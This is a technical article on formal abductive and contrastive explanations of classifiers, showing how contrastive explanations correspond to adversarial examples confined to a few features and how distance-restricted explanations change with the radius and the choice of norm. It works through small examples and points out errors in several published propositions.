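# Contrastive explanations as adversarial examples, and explanations that hold within a distance of the input

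## What do formal explanations and adversarial examples each say about a decision?

A classifier, such as a spam filter or a neural network that names the animal in a photograph, is a function that assigns each possible input to one of a finite number of classes. Formal explanations and adversarial examples are two precise ways of describing how a single decision of a classifier depends on its input. A formal explanation is a set of the input's parts, with a proof that these parts determine the decision or that changing them can change it. An adversarial example is a second input, usually very close to the first, that the classifier puts in a different class. Formal explanations come from automated reasoning and adversarial examples from work on neural networks for images, and for some years the two literatures were largely separate.

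### Classifiers, instances and distances

The parts of an input are its features. For a photograph they are usually the pixel values; for a loan application they might be income, age and the amount requested. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, and an input x = (x₁, …, xₘ) consists of one value from each domain. The classifier κ maps x to a class κ(x). An instance is a particular input v together with its class c = κ(v). Explanations and adversarial examples, as defined here, each concern a single instance.

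Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has three features, each of which can be any real number, and two classes:

κ(x) = 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃; otherwise κ(x) = 0.

Their input is v = (1, 1, 1). Its first feature lies between 0 and 2, and 4 is at least 1 + 1, so the class is 1.

To speak of inputs "close to" v one needs a measure of distance. The usual ones form a family, the ℓp norms. For p ≥ 1, the ℓp distance between two inputs raises the absolute difference in each feature to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root of the sum. Letting p grow without limit gives ℓ∞. The ℓ0 distance follows a rule of its own and simply counts the features that differ. The move from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 4, 5), which leaves the first feature alone and raises the others by 3 and 4, has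 a different length under each:

| Distance | What it measures | From (1, 1, 1) to (1, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (Hamming) | number of features that differ | 2 |
| ℓ1 (Manhattan) | sum of the absolute differences | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ (Chebyshev) | largest single difference | 4 |

The ℓp-ball of radius ε around v contains all inputs within ℓp distance ε of v. Under ℓ∞, every feature may change by up to ε at the same time, whereas under ℓ1, the absolute changes across all features may total at most ε.

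### Adversarial examples and robustness

Given an instance, a norm and a radius ε > 0, an adversarial example is an input x such that

‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ c.

If no such input exists, the classifier is ε-robust at v. In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, with the ℓ1 distance and ε = 1, the point (0, 1, 1) is an adversarial example because its first feature is no longer strictly above 0. With ε = 0.5 there is no adversarial example. The quantity 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ equals 2 at v, and a total change of 0.5 can lower it by at most 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it stays at or above zero, while x₁ stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Under ℓ∞, however, the same radius of 0.5 includes the point (0.6, 1.4, 1.4), where 4x₁ is 2.4 and x₂ + x₃ is 2.8, so the class is 0. Whether the classifier is robust at v therefore depends on the norm as well as the radius.

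The term "adversarial example" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that would move each image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, labelled a series of these altered pictures as ostriches. Random noise is far less effective. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the digits became hard for a person to read, yet about half were still classified correctly. Their adversarial changes to such digits had a standard deviation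 of only about 0.06, and the classifiers they were designed for got every altered digit wrong.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but intentionally worst-case. Such descriptions require that the altered input look natural and that the new class be wrong, conditions missing from the formula above. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still includes both. Because the formula refers only to distance and a difference in class, it also covers inputs that the classifier originally got wrong and, if ε is large enough, a handwritten 3 redrawn until it really is an 8.

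A search like that of Szegedy and colleagues can find an adversarial example, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, because the search only approximates the solution of a hard optimisation problem. A verifier is a program that takes a classifier and a region of inputs, such as an ℓp-ball, and proves that the region contains no adversarial example, finds one, or stops without an answer. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) call such programs robustness tools in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches one of the first two outcomes, but on a complex network it can run past any time limit its user is willing to set.

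### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Formal explanations do not use distance. Each feature is either fixed, meaning it keeps its value in v, or free, meaning it can take any value in its domain, however far from its value in v.

An abductive explanation, or AXp, is an answer to the question "why this class?". It starts from a set X of features that is sufficient for the decision, which means that

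for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set that meets this condition is a weak AXp. The set of all features always qualifies, since fixing every feature leaves only v itself, so the condition alone would permit useless explanations. An AXp is a subset-minimal weak AXp, meaning that none of its proper subsets is sufficient. The literature also calls an AXp a "PI-explanation" or a "sufficient reason" (*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, 2021).

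A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is an answer to "why not another class?". Here the condition on a set Y of features is that

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A set of features Y is a weak CXp if changing the features in Y, while keeping all others fixed, can lead to a different class. It is a CXp if none of its proper subsets is also a weak CXp. This condition differs from sufficiency in logical form as well as in purpose. Sufficiency is a claim about every input that agrees with v on X, while a single input is enough to establish that a set is a weak CXp. A CXp lists the features to change but not their new values, so that input is not part of the explanation.

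*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a classifier that decides whether a university admits a student, using four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and having grades at the expected level. It admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 0.5, and the paper lists that probability for all 16 possible applicants. A student with all four features has a probability of 0.9971. Fixing work experience and grades guarantees admission, because the probability is 0.9057 even without the other two features. Neither feature is enough alone, so the pair is an AXp. Removing any one of the four features never leads to rejection, but removing both work experience and the exam pass lowers the probability to 0.2933, which is below the threshold, so these two features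 form a CXp.

The same student shows the difference between "minimal" and "minimum". The set of being a first-time applicant, passing the exam and having good grades is also sufficient, since a student with these three features and no work experience scores 0.6105. If any of the three is not fixed, a rejection becomes possible, so this set is another AXp. Both AXps are minimal, because removing any feature from either one makes it insufficient. Only the pair of work experience and grades is minimum, because no sufficient set has fewer features. An AXp or CXp in the standard sense need only be minimal, and one instance may have many of each.

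A practical reason to settle for the weaker requirement is that we can test whether a set is minimal without checking all its subsets, whose number doubles with every added feature. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that it is enough to try removing one feature at a time. If a set is sufficient, so is every set that contains it, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could be classified differently. So if some smaller subset were sufficient, removing any one feature outside that subset would also leave a sufficient set, and the test would find it. The same reasoning works for weak CXps, because freeing more features can only add ways of changing the class.

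According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), finding a minimal AXp takes a number of queries to a reasoning program proportional to the number of features, while finding a minimum one can take exponentially many in the worst case. Finding a minimum AXp is hard for Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class that computer scientists believe to be larger than NP.

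Now take the three-feature classifier again, with v = (1, 1, 1) and no limit on distance. Each feature can change the class by itself:

- Free feature 1 and set x₁ = 0. The condition 0 < x₁ fails and the class is 0.
- Free feature 2 and set x₂ = 4. Now x₂ + x₃ is 5, which exceeds 4x₁ = 4, and the class is 0.
- Free feature 3 and set x₃ = 4. The sum is again 5, with the same result.

So {1}, {2} and {3} are all weak CXps. They are also minimal, since the only smaller set is the empty set, and freeing no features leaves the class at 1. Any set of two or three features contains one of them, so it is not minimal. For example, the point (1, 4, 5) from the table of distances belongs to class 0 and differs from v in features 2 and 3, so {2, 3} is a weak CXp but not a CXp. The instance therefore has exactly three CXps.

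A sufficient set must include every feature, because any omitted feature would be free to vary and could change the class. The only AXp is therefore {1, 2, 3}. As an answer to "why class 1?", this means "because the input is exactly (1, 1, 1)", which is correct but not very informative. This is partly because the definition treats large and small changes alike. Feature 1 changes the class as soon as it drops below 0.5, while feature 2 has to rise above 3, and the explanations would be the same if feature 2's threshold were 3,000.

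### Two lines of work

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks took off after a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and soon grew into a large literature on attacks, defences and, later, verification. Formal explanation of machine-learning models is younger. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, dates the field to 2018 and 2019. Two teams started it independently. Shih and colleagues translated certain probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams, a kind of flow chart equivalent to the original, and read off prime implicants. A prime implicant, a term from Boolean function theory, is a combination of feature values that guarantees the outcome but no longer does so if any value is removed. Ignatiev and colleagues started from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. They encoded a neural network as a set of constraints and used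 a solver to check whether fixing only some of the features still forced the prediction. The two approaches lead to equivalent explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva trace contrastive explanations, the counterpart to these, to papers from 2019 and 2020.

Distrust of the popular explanation methods motivated the work in both cases. These methods mostly fit a simple model to samples of the classifier's behaviour, or score the features, and they offer no guarantees. Marques-Silva cites an explanation for a declined loan application that was equally consistent with an approved application. This cannot happen with an AXp, because by definition every input that agrees with it receives the same class.

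The connection between formal explanations and adversarial examples took time to emerge, which is odd in hindsight because both concern how a decision can change. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest a reason: an adversarial example is defined by a distance ε in some norm, while a formal explanation refers only to sets of features. They mention a 2019 result that related the two, but it dealt with explanations of a class in general and did not readily carry over to a single instance. The ℓ0 distance is the obvious way to connect them because it counts changed features, and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses it to match contrastive explanations with adversarial examples that change only a few features. For the other norms, Huang and Marques-Silva changed the explanations instead, requiring them to hold only within distance ε of the input.

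## Why is a contrastive explanation an adversarial example confined to a few features?

Huang and Marques-Silva add a distance condition to the definitions of a weak AXp and a weak CXp. For an input v with class c, a norm ℓp and a radius ε > 0, the two definitions compare as follows.

| A set X is a weak ε-AXp if | A set Y is a weak ε-CXp if |
|---|---|
| for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X | there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y |
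| and ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε, | and ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε |
| κ(x) = c. | and κ(x) ≠ c. |

As before, an ε-AXp or ε-CXp must be subset-minimal. When distance is measured by ℓ0 and ε equals the number of features, every input is within distance ε, so the definitions reduce to those of plain AXps and CXps.

Without the requirement that features outside Y keep their values, the right-hand column is the definition of an adversarial example. A weak ε-CXp is therefore a set of features for which some adversarial example changes no features outside the set. Izza and Marques-Silva use the term "constrained adversarial example" for any adversarial example that must also meet a further condition, such as being an input the user considers possible. For a weak ε-CXp, the further condition is that every feature outside Y stays fixed.

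The three-feature classifier gives class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is again (1, 1, 1). Under ℓ1 with ε = 1, the adversarial example (0, 1, 1) changes only feature 1, so {1} is a weak ε-CXp. If x₁ is fixed at 1, then 4x₁ is 4 and x₂ + x₃ is at most 3 within distance 1, so the class cannot change and {1} is also a weak ε-AXp. At this distance, {1} is the only ε-CXp and the only ε-AXp, whereas the unrestricted AXp contains all three features.

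### Deriving the equivalence

For any input x, let D(x) be the set of features in which x differs from v. Suppose x is an adversarial example within distance ε. By definition, every feature outside D(x) has the same value in x as in v, so x meets all the conditions in the right-hand column with Y = D(x). The features that an adversarial example changes therefore always form a weak ε-CXp.

For the other direction, suppose Y is a weak ε-CXp. By definition there is an input y that agrees with v outside Y, lies within distance ε and has a different class. This y is an adversarial example, and it is known as a witness for Y. It may leave some features in Y unchanged, so in general D(y) is a subset of Y and need not equal it. The two directions together give the equivalence:

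Y is a weak ε-CXp exactly when some adversarial example x within distance ε has D(x) ⊆ Y.

If Y is an ε-CXp, a witness must change every feature in Y. Otherwise D(y) would be a proper subset of Y and, by the first half of the argument, a weak ε-CXp, contradicting the minimality of Y. Conversely, suppose x is an adversarial example in the ball and no other adversarial example there changes only some of the features in D(x). Then D(x) is an ε-CXp, because a smaller weak ε-CXp inside it would have a witness that changes only some of those features, and we assumed there is none. The ε-CXps are therefore the minimal sets of features that adversarial examples within distance ε change, meaning those that contain no other such set.

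The result for AXps follows by negation. A set X fails to be a weak ε-AXp if some input agrees with v on X, lies within distance ε and has a different class. This is also the condition for the features outside X to form a weak ε-CXp. So

X is a weak ε-AXp exactly when freeing all the features outside X yields no adversarial example within distance ε.

If X is empty, every feature is free and the condition is just ε-robustness, which the example satisfies under ℓ1 with ε = 0.5. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that when the classifier is ε-robust at v, there is no ε-CXp and the only ε-AXp is the empty set. No feature has to be fixed to guarantee class c, because every input in the ball already has it.

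The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or on any property of the norm. The condition κ(x) ≠ c can also be replaced by another condition on x. For example, Marques-Silva extends formal explanations to regression models, which output a number instead of a class, by counting the output as changed when it differs from the output at v by more than a threshold δ. Every step of the proof still holds with this condition.

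### One set, many witnesses

The set D(x) leaves out the new feature values in an adversarial example x, so many adversarial examples can have the same D(x). In the example under ℓ1 with ε = 1, the witnesses for {1} are the points (x₁, 1, 1) with 0 ≤ x₁ < 0.5 and the point (2, 1, 1). The points in the first group leave class 1 because 4x₁ is smaller than x₂ + x₃, and (2, 1, 1) leaves it because x₁ reaches its upper limit. The explanation is {1} in both cases, even though x₁ moves in opposite directions. Many other changes to feature 1, such as lowering it to 0.8 or raising it to 1.5, do not change the class.

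The terminology can be confusing. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) uses "contrastive example" as a synonym for "contrastive explanation", so a contrastive example is a set of features, while an adversarial example is an input. The paper also describes such a set as one whose alteration is "sufficient to cause the misclassification". Readers could easily misread this as meaning that every alteration of those features causes the misclassification, when only one needs to.

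Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish the set from the witness and examine what the set omits. Their example has three features, each 0 or 1. The class is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The input (1, 0, 0) has class 0 and, with no limit on distance, two CXps, {2} with witness (1, 1, 0) and {3} with witness (1, 0, 1). Each has only one witness, because a witness for a CXp changes every feature in it and each feature has only one other value. Even so, the sets {2} and {3} do not show that one change is more dependable than the other. Setting x₃ to 1 makes the class 1 whatever the other features are, whereas setting x₂ to 1 works only while x₁ stays at 1.

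The paper proposes a stronger explanation, called a "conjunctive counterfactual explanation", that supplies the missing information. It gives new values for some features and a "support" of other features that must keep their old values. It guarantees that every input meeting both requirements has a class other than c. We can compute such an explanation by taking a witness for a CXp and finding an AXp for that witness. This AXp must contain the whole CXp. Otherwise, we could return an omitted feature to its value in v without bringing back class c, so the CXp would not have been minimal. The remaining features of the AXp are the support. For the witness (1, 0, 1), the AXp is {3}, so there is no support. For (1, 1, 0), it is {1, 2}, so feature 1 is the support for changing feature 2.

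Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on tree ensembles and neural networks. Its explanations generally changed no more features than those of popular methods that return a single altered input, and each came with a guarantee that covers a region of inputs. An ordinary CXp has no such guarantee, and an adversarial example's guarantee covers only that one input.

### Fewest features or shortest distance

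"Small change" also has different meanings in the two literatures. In work on adversarial examples, it usually means a short distance from the input in some norm. For a CXp, it means a change to a set of features from which none can be left out. The example under ℓ∞ shows how much these meanings can differ.

Suppose every feature may move by up to r. The most effective way to leave class 1 is to lower x₁ by r and raise x₂ and x₃ by r each. Then

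4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = 4(1 − r) − 2(1 + r) = 2 − 6r,

which is negative as soon as r exceeds 1/3. If only x₁ may move, the same quantity is 4(1 − r) − 2 = 2 − 4r, which is negative only when r exceeds 1/2. So the nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond 1/3 and change all three features, while the sparsest ones that are still reasonably close lie just beyond 1/2 and change one. (Strictly speaking there is no single nearest adversarial example, since at exactly 1/3 the class is still 1.)

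For ε = 0.6, the ball contains adversarial examples that change every feature and others that change only the first. The point (0.65, 1.35, 1.35) is at distance 0.35 and has class 0, because 4x₁ is 2.6 and x₂ + x₃ is 2.7. The point (0.45, 1, 1) is at distance 0.55 and also has class 0. The only ε-CXp is {1}. The features changed by the nearer point form a weak ε-CXp, but it is no use as an explanation because it includes every feature.

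We also cannot get from the nearer point to the sparser one by undoing changes. Returning x₂ and x₃ to 1 gives (0.65, 1, 1), where 4x₁ is 2.6 and x₂ + x₃ is 2, so the class is 1 again. Feature 1 has to move further to change the class alone than it did when the other features also changed. Whether a set of features is minimal therefore depends on all the inputs in the ball, and we cannot determine it by checking which changes in one adversarial example are necessary.

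The norm explains much of the gap between the nearest and the sparsest adversarial examples. Under ℓ∞, once one feature has moved by r, all the others can move by up to r without increasing the distance, so an attack that minimizes ℓ∞ distance gains nothing by leaving a useful feature unchanged. Under ℓ1, every change adds to the distance, and a unit of change in x₁ has four times the effect of a unit in x₂ or x₃. The nearest adversarial examples therefore change only x₁, which makes them the sparsest too. The radius also matters. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.35, the input can leave class 1 only if all three features change, so {1, 2, 3} is an ε-CXp.

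### When distance is the number of changed features

Under ℓ0, the two meanings coincide for every classifier. Suppose the classifier has at least two classes, and let d be the smallest number of features in which any input of another class differs from v. Then the smallest CXp with no distance limit has exactly d features.

To prove this, let d be the smallest ℓ0 distance from v at which the class changes, and take an input x of another class at that distance. The set D(x) of features in which x differs from v is a weak CXp with d features, so it contains a CXp with at most d. Take any CXp Y and a witness y. Because Y is minimal, y differs from v in every feature in Y and no others, so its ℓ0 distance from v is the number of features in Y. That number is at least d because y belongs to another class. Hence every CXp has at least d features, and at least one has exactly d.

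In the admissions example from Shih and colleagues, the smallest CXp has two features, work experience and the exam pass, and the nearest rejected applicant is at ℓ0 distance 2. The same reasoning shows that the ε-CXps for an ℓ0 radius of k are exactly the unrestricted CXps with at most k features. Increasing k can add larger CXps but doesn't remove any smaller ones.

The result gives the size of the smallest CXp, but not which features it contains. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* claims that Y is a weak CXp exactly when there is an adversarial example at an ℓ0 distance equal to the number of features in Y. If Y is a weak CXp, such an adversarial example does exist, provided "at" means "within", since a witness changes at most that many features. For the converse, the proof shows only that some weak CXp of that size exists. It builds one from the features that the adversarial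 example changes, which may not be the features in Y. For example, being a first-time applicant and passing the exam do not form a weak CXp, even though there is an adversarial example at distance 2, because work experience and good grades guarantee admission without them.

Ignatiev and colleagues reach the ℓ0 connection through the philosophy of counterfactuals, in which "if A were the case, B would be" is true if B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. When the worlds are inputs and closeness is ℓ0 distance, the closest worlds with a different class are the nearest adversarial examples. Listing them all requires finding every minimum CXp and then every witness for each. Their example has two such inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). With real-valued features the list can be infinite, and computing it may be infeasible even though each CXp is a finite set.

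### A bound that does not hold

The papers that introduced the link for general norms state part of it incorrectly. Proposition 3 of Huang and Marques-Silva, in the version of December 2024, starts from an input x and its set of changed features D(x). Its first part is the direction proved above: if x is an adversarial example, D(x) is a weak ε-CXp. The second part claims that if D(x) is a weak ε-CXp, then there is an adversarial example y with

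‖y − v‖ₚ ≤ ‖x − v‖ₚ.

The paper's own classifier provides a counterexample to the proposition. Under ℓ1 with ε = 1, let x = (0.9, 1, 1), so that D(x) = {1}. This set is a weak ε-CXp, with (0, 1, 1) as a witness. The distance from x to v is 0.1, so the proposition implies an adversarial example within 0.1 of v. But the classifier is ε-robust at v under ℓ1 even for ε = 0.5, so every input within 0.1 of v has class 1. If we replaced 0.9 with 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the proposition would imply adversarial examples arbitrarily close to v.

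The mistake is in the last step of the proof sketch, which takes a witness y for D(x) and asserts that y is no further from v than x is. The definition of a weak ε-CXp contains no such limit. The input x serves only to pick out a set of features, and the distance it happened to move them has no bearing on how far a witness must move them. The correct conclusion is that there is an adversarial example y with

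D(y) ⊆ D(x) and ‖y − v‖ₚ ≤ ε.

*Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and a paper by Izza and Marques-Silva build on this work and repeat the error. Both add the assumption that x lies within distance ε of v, but the point (0.9, 1, 1) satisfies that assumption, so the counterexample still applies. Izza and Marques-Silva do, however, correctly say just before their proposition that if a weak ε-CXp exists, so does an adversarial example consistent with it.

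The original bound is true under ℓ0, because the distance from x to v is the number of features in D(x), and a witness for D(x) cannot change more features than that. For the other norms, the error is easy to fix and has little effect. When Izza and Marques-Silva compute explanations, they give a robustness tool ε and a set of fixed features, and the tool's output depends only on whether an adversarial example exists within ε.

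## How does an explanation change with the radius and the norm?

An ε-AXp X guarantees class c only for inputs that agree with v on X and lie within distance ε of v. In the three-feature example under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.75, the set {1} is an ε-AXp, because with x₁ fixed at 1 the sum x₂ + x₃ is at most 3.5, which is below 4x₁ = 4. The guarantee does not cover the point (1, 2.1, 2.1), which also has x₁ = 1 but lies at distance 1.1 and has class 0.

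Unlike an unrestricted AXp, an ε-AXp for a declined loan application can also match an approved one that lies outside the ball. Anyone who shares an ε-AXp therefore has to include the input, the norm and the radius.

An ε-CXp depends less on the distance limit, because it needs only one witness and that witness still exists when we remove the limit. Every ε-CXp is therefore also an unrestricted weak CXp, although a smaller set may be enough to change the class at a greater distance.

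### The radius at which a set can change the class

For a linear score we can calculate exactly when freeing a set of features allows the class to change. Suppose the classifier gives class c as long as the score b + Σwᵢxᵢ is at least 0, and let the margin m be the score at v. If we free a set S and move each feature i in it by δᵢ, the score changes by the sum of wᵢδᵢ over S. The class changes if the score falls by more than m. How far it can fall depends on the norm:

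- Under ℓ∞, every free feature can move by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so the largest possible fall is ε·Σ|wᵢ|.
- Under ℓ1, the free features share a total movement of ε. A unit of movement in feature i lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the best use of the total is to spend it all on the feature with the largest weight, and the fall is ε·max|wᵢ|.
- Under ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fall to ε·√(Σwᵢ²). Moving each feature in proportion to its weight reaches that limit.

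Freeing S therefore allows a change of class exactly when

ε·Σ|wᵢ| > m for ℓ∞, ε·√(Σwᵢ²) > m for ℓ2, ε·max|wᵢ| > m for ℓ1,

where the sums and the maximum run over the features in S. The formulas assume that features can take any real value. A bounded domain can only make a change of class harder.

In the example the score is 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, the margin is 2 and the weights have sizes 4, 1 and 1. The classifier's other condition, 0 < x₁ < 2, has no effect on the explanations. It fails only once x₁ has moved by 1, and x₁ can already change the class alone, through the score, after moving by slightly more than 0.5. Solving the formulas for ε gives the radius that each set has to exceed:

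| Free features | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 2/6 ≈ 0.333 | 2/√18 ≈ 0.471 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/√17 ≈ 0.485 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.414 | 2 |
| {2} or {3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Moving a single feature by r covers a distance of r under all three norms. The norms differ only when several features move together. Under ℓ∞, moving more features by up to the same amount adds no distance, so combinations succeed at a smaller radius, while under ℓ1 adding a second feature never helps.

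A similar calculation works for some neural networks. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models whose score is a sum of small networks, each taking only a few features as input. For each small network, they find the most it can lower the score when its free features vary within distance ε. If these losses add up to no more than the margin, the fixed features are sufficient. When each small network is a linear function of one feature, this condition is the ℓ∞ formula above.

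Under the other norms the test is stricter than necessary, because it applies the limit ε to each component separately, whereas the limit for a real input applies to all its features together. In the example under ℓ1 with ε = 0.4, the losses are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Their sum of 2.4 exceeds the margin, yet the classifier is robust at that radius. Refaeli and colleagues also state a theorem, for every ℓp norm, that their method finds a minimum AXp when the components can be grouped into small sets with no features in common. The example is a counterexample under ℓ1, because the method would fix one feature when none needs to be fixed. Their experiments use ℓ∞, where the problem does not arise.

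### From no features to all of them

Under ℓ∞, the example goes through six different answers as the radius grows.

| Radius | ε-CXps | ε-AXps |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | ∅ |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

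The ε-CXps are the minimal sets of features that can change the class at the given radius. They determine the ε-AXps, because a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every ε-CXp.

When ε is just above 1/3, the class changes only if all three features move against it, so fixing any one of them prevents the change. Class 1 then has three equally good explanations, each with one feature. Features 2 and 3 appear in no explanation when ε is between 0.5 and 1, but they reappear above 1. The classifier still uses them at ε = 0.75, even though the explanation there omits them.

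ℓ2 produces the same six rows at different radii, with the changes at 0.471, 0.485, 0.5, 1.414 and 2. The rows in which feature 1 needs help from another feature now fill a band less than 0.03 wide, compared with about 0.17 under ℓ∞. An experimenter who tried ℓ2 radii in steps of 0.1 would never see the row with three AXps.

Under ℓ1 the explanations change at only two radii, 0.5 and 2. Up to 0.5 there is no ε-CXp. Above 0.5 and up to 2, {1} is the only ε-CXp and the only ε-AXp. Above 2, the explanations are those in the table's last row. For any linear score under ℓ1, a set of features can change the class only if its member with the largest |wᵢ| can do so alone, so each ε-CXp has exactly one feature. The only ε-AXp is therefore the set of all features with ε·|wᵢ| > m, which can only gain features as ε grows.

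The differences between norms become much larger when there are many features. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and the classifier uses a linear score in which every pixel has weight 1 and the margin is 7.84. Under ℓ∞ the classifier is robust up to a radius of 0.01. At 0.02 we can free at most 392 pixels, so every ε-AXp contains the other 392, and at 0.1 every ε-AXp contains 706. Under ℓ2 the classifier is robust up to 0.28, and at 0.56 an ε-AXp contains 588 pixels. Under ℓ1 the ε-AXp is empty up to a radius of 7.84 and contains the whole image beyond it. Without knowing the norm, we can therefore tell very little from a radius about how much change an explanation covers.

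### What is monotone in the radius

Some quantities can move in only one direction as the radius grows, for any classifier and any norm. Let ε < η.

If Y is a weak ε-CXp, it has a witness within distance ε of v. The same witness lies within any larger distance η, so Y is also a weak η-CXp. A set of features that can change the class at one radius can therefore do so at every larger radius.

Weak AXps behave in the opposite way. As the radius grows, a set can stop being a weak AXp but cannot become one. If X is a weak η-AXp, every input in the larger ball that agrees with v on X has class c. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so X is also a weak ε-AXp.

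The size of a minimum AXp therefore never falls as the radius grows. A smallest sufficient set at a larger radius η is also sufficient at a smaller radius ε, so the minimum at ε cannot be larger. In the table, the minimum sizes are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. By the same argument, the size of a minimum CXp never rises once the radius is large enough to include an adversarial example. In the table, it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then stays at 1.

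None of this holds for the lists of AXps and CXps, because a set can stop being minimal while remaining valid, or become minimal because a smaller set is no longer valid. As ε grows, the number of ε-AXps in the table goes from one to three, two, one, two and then one, so Huang and Marques-Silva's claim that this number never decreases is false.

Their own paper contains another counterexample, which they use instead to show that an ε-CXp need not be a CXp at a larger radius. It has two features and the input (1, 1) with class 1. The points (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0) have class 0, and in the version that Izza and colleagues published later, every other point has class 1. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.5, the only class 0 point within the radius is (0.5, 0.5). The only CXp is {1, 2}, which the earlier paper misprints as {3, 4}, and the AXps are {1} and {2}. With ε = 1, all three class 0 points are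 within the radius, the CXps are {1} and {2}, and the only AXp is {1, 2}, so the number of AXps falls from two to one.

Izza and colleagues replaced the claim with one about weak explanations, that the numbers of weak AXps and weak CXps are both non-decreasing in ε. This is right for weak CXps, but the next proposition, which is correct, implies that the number of weak AXps is non-increasing. From the top of the table to the bottom, the number of weak CXps is 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and the number of weak AXps is 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The two numbers always add up to 8, the number of subsets of three features, because a set is a weak AXp exactly when the features outside it do not form a weak CXp.

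They also give an example in which the smallest explanation disappears as the radius grows. It has three features, the input (1, 1, 1) and the ℓ1 distance. At radius 1 there are two adversarial examples, one changing features 1 and 2 and the other changing features 2 and 3. Fixing feature 2 blocks both, so {2} is an AXp, and {1, 3} is another. Radius 1.5 adds two more adversarial examples, one changing only feature 1 and the other only feature 3. Now {1, 3} is the only AXp, so feature 2 is no longer in any explanation.

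A program that returns one minimal AXp can even return a smaller set at a larger radius. Suppose it starts with all features fixed and tries to free them in the order 1, 2, 3, keeping each one free if the class stays safe. In the running example under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.45, it can free feature 1, because the possible fall is then only 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. It must keep features 2 and 3 fixed, because freeing either would raise the possible fall to 2.25, so it returns {2, 3}. With ε = 0.75, it cannot free feature 1 but can free the other two, so it returns {1}. The minimum size of an AXp is 1 at both radii.

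In practice, the average explanation tends to grow with the radius. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that on MNIST, increasing the radius by half, from 0.008 to 0.012, raised the mean explanation size from 87.5 to 219.5 pixels and the average computing time from 63 to 110 seconds. Sizes also differed greatly between images, and at radius 0.008 the standard deviation was 113.8 pixels, more than the mean.

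### Empty explanations and unlimited ones

At the smallest radii the classifier is ε-robust at v, so the ε-AXp is empty. The decision can still depend on the input, and it can be wrong even though the classifier is robust there.

Under this definition, the further an input is from the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes, the larger the range of radii at which its explanation is empty. An empty explanation gives a user little idea why the classifier chose class c, though it does give some information about how stable the decision is. Izza and Marques-Silva treat this case as a sign that the radius is wrong. Their procedure for finding an ε-CXp first searches for an adversarial example with every feature free, and if there is none, it reports that ε is too small and stops.

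Empty explanations are common at the radii that researchers use. For a diabetes dataset with eight features, Refaeli and colleagues found the exact minimum AXp of each of the 154 test cases by trying subsets in order of size, with ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞. The mean size was 0.62 features, so more than a third of the cases must have had an empty explanation, since a non-empty one has at least one feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that on two credit datasets, with ε = 0.01, too few inputs had a non-trivial explanation to give a meaningful average.

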